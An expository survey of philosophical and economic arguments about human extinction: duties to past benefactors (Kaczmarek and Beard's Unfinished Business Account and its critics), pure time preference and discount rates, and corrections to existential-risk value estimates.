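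The argument starts from a case called Liver Transplant. Jeff needs a new liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, donates part of his liver, which shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would feel that Jeff has wronged Michael. Michael is no worse off than if Jeff had lived soberly for decades, since he loses ten years either way, but his sacrifice has achieved much less.

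Kaczmarek and Beard generalise from this in their Unfinished Business Account. It applies when a person makes a great sacrifice to do something supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that her act will enable someone else to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, the beneficiary wrongs her.

In humanity's case, the benefactors are past people who made sacrifices for later generations, and we are the beneficiaries. Part of the good they made possible lies in lives not yet lived, and we would waste that part if we ended humanity.

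Bad luck can also waste a sacrifice. If Jeff had looked after himself and died in a car crash after four months, Michael's gift would have achieved just as little, but Jeff would not have wronged him. The account allows for this if we read "failure to promote" as a failure by someone who could have acted differently. On that reading, no one would be wronged if an unstoppable asteroid ended humanity, but we would wrong our benefactors if we saw an asteroid coming and ignored it.

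Unintended benefits are harder for the account to handle. We owe a great deal to people who never meant to help us, including enslaved labourers who had no choice. The account covers only sacrifices that people made voluntarily and expected to do some good, so these labourers have no complaint under it, however much they lost. It is also unclear how far ahead a benefactor has to look, since someone who went hungry so that her grandchildren could go to school probably had no view about the next million years.

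The account might also seem to let the dead extort things from us by making sacrifices for causes we do not share, so Kaczmarek and Beard set two limits. Nobody can, by making a sacrifice, oblige another person to accept a greater one. Obligations to the past should also broadly fit our own long-term interests and conception of a good life if they are to be decisive.

These limits also matter for bodily integrity. Humanity can continue only if some people have children, but a duty to the dead that forced anyone through pregnancy would be hard to accept. Michael was free to refuse the operation. If a person's interests and idea of a good life can override the duty, it does not require unwilling people to have children, though it may still require the rest of us to protect the world in which willing people can have them.

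### Finneron-Burns's answer

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replied that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and that the case against extinction depends on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits. Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* describes her objections in more detail and answers them.

Kaczmarek and Beard had described the benefactor as trusting the beneficiary to make good use of the sacrifice. Finneron-Burns objects that trust needs a prior agreement, which we cannot have with the dead. On this view, if I give my neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, and they renovate their kitchen instead, they have not betrayed my trust. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have betrayed it, but perhaps with adequate justification, since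 giving up the kitchen would also be a sacrifice. They hold that a benefactor trusts others to respond to moral reasons, which requires neither an agreement nor obedience to the benefactor's wishes.

Finneron-Burns also looks for the point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile and our duty is complete, and finds problems with each candidate. Kaczmarek and Beard deny that such a point exists. In their view, a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and it is always better to make it more so. This removes the ambiguity, but it also means that our duty is never complete, so other considerations have to determine when we may stop.

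Her other objection concerns who would receive the benefit. If it is humanity, she says, the benefit must be a longer lifespan for the species, so a single human who lived for two billion years would benefit humanity more than six billion people living together for five thousand years. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that humanity's value need not consist in how long it lasts, but they prefer to say that the beneficiaries are future people. Finneron-Burns thinks this begs the question against anyone who doubts that existence can be a benefit.

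Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume existential benefits, but deny that this begs the question against people who hold the No Complainants Claim. Those people deny that anyone can complain about missing such a benefit, and here the complaints come only from the dead. The reply is good because it uses the first step of the 2019 argument without the doubtful second step. It will not persuade someone who thinks a thing can be good for a person only if it is better for them than the alternative.

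Kaczmarek and Beard point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders during the Cold War and helped to avert a nuclear war. Many people now alive would never have existed if such a war had happened, so they are not better off than they would otherwise have been. If their gratitude makes sense, existence is probably good for them. One could instead say that the survival of civilisation was good without being good for anyone in particular, but Kaczmarek and Beard do not find this appealing.

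The exchange led Kaczmarek and Beard to reconsider their formulation, which applies only if the benefactor expects to enable a greater good than she gives up. If Michael gave up ten years so that Jeff could have five, the account would not apply, though Jeff would still seem to wrong Michael by wasting those five. They suggest that enabling "some" good might be enough, but warn that this may cause other complications.

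### How strong is the duty?

Other considerations can outweigh a duty of this kind. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, its strength depends on at least three things: how worthwhile the past sacrifices would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits with what we would be disposed to do anyway. For a cheap precaution against an engineered pandemic, all three favour acting. A longer and better future also strengthens the duty, because it makes the sacrifices more worthwhile.

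The duty is much weaker in Parfit's original case, where each person would have to give up about 920 years of life to keep humanity going. A soldier who died at twenty gave up perhaps sixty, and Michael gave up ten. Kaczmarek and Beard treat forgoing a benefit as a sacrifice in the kitchen example, and they hold that no one can oblige us to sacrifice more than they themselves did. By that limit, our forebears could not require us to refuse the thousand-year lives. They would have a stronger complaint if we ended humanity for little gain.

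Without past sacrifices, there would be no such duty. The first generation of humans, or one whose ancestors had never done anything for posterity, could end the species without wronging anyone in this way. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that such people could still have a non-moral reason to continue the species, because they could recognise that future lives might be wonderful and feel inspired to work for them. Once some people had made sacrifices for that future, extinction would wrong them.

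### Reasons that need no victim

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, uses the same phrase for a different idea. He is sceptical of duties to past people and sets them aside. He argues that extinction would be bad because it would prevent further good cultural developments. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, but people went from discovering cells to editing genes in less than 400 years, so there is little reason to think that humanity has exhausted its potential. Knutzen holds that the reasons to continue come from goods such as knowledge and beauty. Justice and the relief of hunger may be more urgent, but they concern how people should live if humanity continues and do not give us a reason to continue it.

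This explains why extinction might be regrettable even if nobody had ever made a sacrifice. But it does not identify anyone extinction would wrong, and Scanlon's impersonalist restriction would stop a contractualist from using it to reject a principle. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) also argues that if a species' history has meaning as an individual life does, the resulting reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from Knutzen's.

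Frick's appeal to the final value of humanity also has a problem. Frick says we can cherish something without wanting more of it, and uses this to try to explain why we should prolong humanity without making it more numerous. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), replies that humanity is like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. If "humanity" means only human beings, valuing it without wanting more of them would permit extinction. If it means something more, such as human abilities and achievements, Frick has to explain how that could continue without new people.

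In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against every view that adds some further value to the wellbeing of future people, including Frick's and Kaczmarek and Beard's. Suppose the future would contain 501 lives at wellbeing −1 and 499 at +1, for a total of −2. If humanity's survival were worth 3 in itself, it would be better for humanity to continue, even though the lives would be bad on balance. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the extra value disappears in exactly the cases where it would lead to this conclusion. The objection is weaker against Kaczmarek and Beard than against Frick, because on their view past sacrifices become more worthwhile only if they lead to something good, and a future that is bad on balance arguably does not qualify.

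Owen Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad, in a 2025 paper whose abstract Queen's University has posted. The idea is attractive because a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Clifton concludes that this explanation fares worse than the utilitarian one because it faces stronger versions of similar objections. Many people think we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people, and he argues that we likewise have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people.

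## Should the wellbeing of future people count for less than ours?

Most of what humanity would lose through extinction lies in the future, so the size of the loss depends on whether wellbeing counts for less because it comes later. Economists usually discuss this with a rule that goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much wellbeing from another dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The term ηg allows for the likelihood that future people will need another dollar less than we do. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which we would still discount their consumption if they were no richer than us.

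Ramsey thought δ should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit agreed, and rejected six arguments for discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Lateness is often correlated with something that does matter, such as greater wealth or a higher chance that nobody will be there to benefit, but Parfit thought we should allow for that factor directly. Otherwise we would discount the wellbeing of poor people in the future just because others born at the same time are rich.

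The best-known dispute about δ concerned climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, while the American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Wellbeing a century from now counts for about 90% as much as present wellbeing at Stern's rate and about 23% as much at Nordhaus's, which is a large part of why Stern recommended much faster cuts in emissions. Nordhaus attributed Stern's position to British utilitarianism. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference. Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about η. Nordhaus favoured a fairly high value, which he took to express aversion to inequality between generations. Stern and Chris Taylor replied that if η were 3, it would be worth taking money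 from a rich person to help someone with a fifth as much, even if over 99% of it was lost in the transfer. At that value, a dollar would be worth 5³, or 125, times as much to the poorer person.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Stern's 0.1% represents an assumed yearly risk that humanity will die out for reasons unconnected with the decision, rather than a preference for the present. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, and a thousand years about 37%. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, defend this "extinction discounting" on the grounds that it treats everyone equally, provided that they exist.

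The discount rate should include only risks that our choice leaves unchanged. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% and a policy would halve it permanently. If wellbeing is otherwise steady, the expected future is worth about 500 years of present wellbeing without the policy and about 1,000 with it, so the policy adds about 500 years. An analyst who discounted both futures at a fixed 0.2% would value them equally and conclude that the policy was worthless. Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, therefore follow the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who would count all the wellbeing that such a change puts at stake.

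### Four grounds for a positive δ

Beard and Kaczmarek's paper mainly aims to defend pure time preference, without claiming that present wellbeing is better than future wellbeing. Parents can care more about their own child without thinking that the child's wellbeing is worth more than a stranger's, and we may have similar reasons to care more about people who are closer to us in time.

One argument for counting future people's wellbeing for less appeals to equality. If they will be better off than us, an egalitarian has less reason to make sacrifices for them. Economists usually allow for this by raising η, but Beard and Kaczmarek object that η should measure only how consumption affects wellbeing, which is a matter of fact. (Maskin made a similar point about the Genesis Problem.) Beard and Kaczmarek would raise δ instead. They answer Parfit's worry about the future poor by saying that the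 rich of that time should bear the main responsibility for helping them. Sacrifices for today's poor would have been a heavy burden for wealthy Victorians, whereas today's billionaires could do much more and still be extremely well off.

This argument from equality depends on continued economic growth. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that if a catastrophe left later people worse off, equality would favour them instead. The argument also stretches the meaning of δ, which normally excludes the effects of growing wealth, though Beard and Kaczmarek think this may be just a dispute about words.

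Special duties are another ground for discounting. We owe more to our families, colleagues and fellow citizens than to strangers, and such ties weaken over time. Mogensen calls his version of this argument discounting for kinship. It gives an individual no reason to favour a stranger born in 2100 over one born in 2300, but he argues that a group can have reasons that none of its members has. Suppose two parents can save exactly two of three drowning people, who are one parent's son, the other parent's daughter, and a stranger to both parents. Neither parent has a reason to prefer saving both children to saving their own child and the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, the next generation are the children of everyone now alive, taken together, and later generations are more distant relatives.

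Kinship can justify only limited discounting, because it adds to the concern we owe to any stranger. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the wellbeing of people 500 years from now would count for 1/1,710 as much as ours, which we could defend only if we would also favour one of our own over 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500. He also concedes that distance in the family tree matters rather than time itself, which is why Beard and Kaczmarek do not think kinship can fully explain pure time preference.

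Their next ground for discounting is that the existence of future people depends on what happens now. One consideration is the background risk of extinction. They would not always discount by the exact probability of extinction, since someone who dislikes uncertainty might discount more, and someone who cares most about the futures in which humanity survives might discount less. Another is the view, which Dasgupta supports with his Replacement case, that people whose existence depends on our choices count for less. On an extreme version, only people now alive count, and the discount rate would be the yearly death rate of about 0.8%. A milder version would not support a constant δ, because the share of people whose existence depends on our choices rises over time but cannot exceed 100%, so after a few centuries the weight given to future people would stop falling.

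Harry Lloyd (2021) offers the last ground in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*. He holds that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his example, a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he asked would save the 5,000. Lloyd explains this with "regions of moral concern". A person's region contains every event that the laws of physics still allow them to influence, and so every event they might have a duty to influence. The woman's region overlaps more with the regions of the first missile's victims than with those of the second's. Lloyd thinks that sharing so many possible burdens creates a special obligation, much as friendship does.

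Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that merely possible burdens matter so much. People alive today could have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty to pay reparations. They argue that it would be absurd if this possibility strengthened what we owe one another, perhaps enough to outweigh real debts to the descendants of slaves. Relying on actual burdens would not help Lloyd either. If a man could save either his daughter or his ex-wife from a fire, he should obviously save his daughter, even though he shares more duties with his ex-wife, including those towards their children.

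### Help travels in one direction

Beard and Kaczmarek think the four grounds are strongest together, because all reflect the fact that we can influence the future but not the past. Only people alive now can still help those who need it now, whereas future people can receive help from both us and their own contemporaries.

Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining accident. Two shafts, A and B, each hold injured miners and miners who can help, but people can move only from A to B. Suppose each shaft has ten able miners, who can each give one unit of help. If those in A divide their help equally between the shafts, the injured in A receive five units and those in B receive fifteen. Both groups receive ten only if all the able miners in A help in A. They conclude that we can value everyone equally and still give priority to the people only we can reach. They think it matters more that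 everyone receives equal care than that each of us cares equally about everyone.

In a second case, two miners in shaft C can save a third, and one rescuer is enough. In shaft D, 200 miners can save up to 100 others, and each rescuer can save one. Someone in C who refuses to help leaves the whole burden to one other person, but in D another 99 people could also refuse and everyone could still be saved. Beard and Kaczmarek think the duty to help is therefore stronger in C, and that for the same reason our duty to people in the present is stronger than our duty to future people.

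Beard and Kaczmarek credit the philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Theron Pummer with asking what would follow if we knew that future people would refuse to help each other. They call this an important challenge and leave it for later work. The problem is serious because if the able miners in B did nothing, those in A would have to divide their help equally for both groups to receive the same amount, and the reason to favour A would disappear. It may be unfair to make the miners in A do other people's work, but that is a claim about how much we can ask of the helpers rather than about equal care.

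### How much can we ask of the first generation?

A third case does concern the burden on the helpers. A miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues. She can help them more easily than people on the surface could, but it would be unfair to leave the whole rescue to her for that reason. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we are in a similar position because early investments have longer to grow.

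The economist Kenneth Arrow made a related argument. Suppose that only the first generation can make an investment, and that each unit of wellbeing it gives up produces 0.002 units a year for ever. If δ is zero, the gains match the sacrifice after 500 years and then grow without limit, so the first generation should give up almost everything. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". If δ is 1%, the gains are worth only 0.2 units for each unit given up, so the investment is not worthwhile. At Stern's 0.1% they are worth two units, so allowing for extinction risk alone may still leave the first generation with a heavy burden.

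Chichilnisky and colleagues answer a different argument of Arrow's, that treating an endless series of generations equally is logically impossible. They show that it is possible if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. They say much less about the burden. They also report that Arrow thought the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on δ.

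Beard and Kaczmarek judge whether a sacrifice is fair by comparing its benefits with the long-term rate of interest. At 3% interest, giving up one unit now should produce more than 19 units in a century. A smaller return might still exceed what was given up, but they think demanding the sacrifice would exploit the present generation for its position in time. They regard the interest rate as a collective judgement, though perhaps only a prudential one, about the value of using resources over a longer period.

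The appeal to market interest rates is the weakest part of the case for discounting future people's wellbeing. As Chichilnisky and colleagues point out, interest rates result from many people's private choices in imperfect markets and are rarely a guide to what is ethical. Future people have no part in these choices. By Ramsey's rule, the interest rate may already reflect savers' impatience and expected growth, so using it to justify impatience is partly circular. It could at most be a rough check on whether we are asking too much of people today.

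### Does discounting weaken the case for preventing extinction?

Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that pure time preference reduces our obligation to prevent existential catastrophe, but that the reduction is "relatively small and unimportant". They also conclude that such a preference makes securing a future more important relative to maximising the total wellbeing in that future. Here they have in mind an argument about "astronomical waste" that they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that we should hurry to settle the stars because so many more people could then live. But Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first.

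The table tests both claims for a constant δ and an endless future with steady wellbeing. Its values are in years of present wellbeing.

| δ | Preventing immediate extinction | Doubling wellbeing from year 1,000 onwards | First value divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 370 | about 2.7 |
| 1% | 100 | about 0.005 | about 21,000 |

The second conclusion is well supported here. At the higher rate, improvements that begin in a thousand years are worth almost nothing, but preventing extinction is still worth a century of present wellbeing.

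The first does not, at least if δ is constant. Raising δ from 0.1% to 1% makes survival worth a tenth as much compared with helping people today. With eight billion people, lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one in a million is worth eight million years of life at the lower rate and 800,000 at the higher one. If the same money could instead give two million years of life to people now alive, reducing the risk would be the better choice at 0.1% but not at 1%. Precautions that cost very little would be worthwhile at either rate.

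But a constant rate may discount future lives too heavily. At 1% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now. Lloyd rejects any such result, so he thinks the weight on future lives should level off above zero. Our priorities would then change predictably over time, which some economists and philosophers consider irrational. Mogensen replies that different generations have different loyalties, so we should not expect them to agree.

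Even if future lives always have some minimum weight, the best use of money can depend on how large that minimum is. Lloyd compares two uses of $3,500. Given to a malaria charity, it saves about one life. Spent on preventing extinction from biotechnology, it would add 500 future lives on the most favourable published estimate. If distant lives have a weight well below 1/500, the malaria charity is the better choice, and Lloyd finds this plausible. Mogensen's suggested minimum is 1/500, which makes the two options almost equal. On the least favourable estimate, the $3,500 would add only half a future life, so the malaria charity would be better even without discounting.

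The mineshaft argument supports Beard and Kaczmarek's first conclusion better than their claim about size does. We have less reason to help later people if others can help them, but nobody born after this century can prevent humanity from dying out during it. The main reason for discounting is therefore much weaker for risks that only we can reduce. Beard and Kaczmarek come close to saying this when they discuss a choice between averting an early catastrophe and averting a later one that future generations could still deal with.

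### Other reasons to revise the value of survival

David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds lower values for reducing existential risk without assuming any pure time preference. His first correction is to consider risk in each century instead of over the whole future. Bostrom calculated that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million, and we have little control over risks in distant centuries.

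Thorstad's second correction is to count the risks that remain after we reduce one of them. If the total risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so avoiding one catastrophe gains far less than a million years. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1% might cost as little as $0.13 per year of life. With a total risk of 20%, Thorstad's lowest estimate is $50 per year of life, or $250 if the programme reduces risk only in the present century. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. His argument is much weaker if risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which he doubts.

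His third correction concerns population forecasts, some of which assume about ten billion people for millions of years. If birth rates stay at the low levels many demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save at most about 30,000 future lives in expectation, compared with eight million if there were eight trillion future lives. Most of the 20 to 30 billion would live within the next few centuries, so discounting would also make less difference to their total value.

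*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises a different challenge by arguing that other ways of improving the long-term future may be as valuable as reducing existential risk. In its main example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so minimising existential risk would be the wrong policy. That policy would be right if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless, but the paper argues against this, partly because groups with very different values might divide the future's resources between them.

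The example depends on the loss being permanent. The paper suggests that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or that the first division of resources in space could last. It considers some "lock-in" of this kind this century at least as likely as extinction. It recommends working on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

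Pure time preference can count against reducing existential risk when doing so makes life worse in the near future. If the 5% loss of wellbeing under the world government is permanent, a constant δ reduces it by about the same proportion as the loss from extinction, so the government is still the worse choice. If the loss lasts only a century, the answer depends on δ. With no discounting and a million-year future, the loss is equivalent to five years of present wellbeing and the gain to about 10,000. With δ at 1%, the loss is about three years and the gain is at most one, so the government is again the worse choice.

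### Obligations to past, future and humanity

In *Evaluating Extreme Technological Risk*, their chapter in the programme's own book, Beard and Kaczmarek (2024) take what they call a social contract based approach. The chapter begins with the intergenerational nature of the social contract, then turns to our obligations to the past, to the future and finally to humanity as a whole.

The paper on time preference cites the chapter when it discusses "Burkean" projects, which are so large that several generations have to work on them together. They are named after Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Beard and Kaczmarek reject Lloyd's idea that merely possible burdens create special obligations, but they accept that working together on a moral project can create them.
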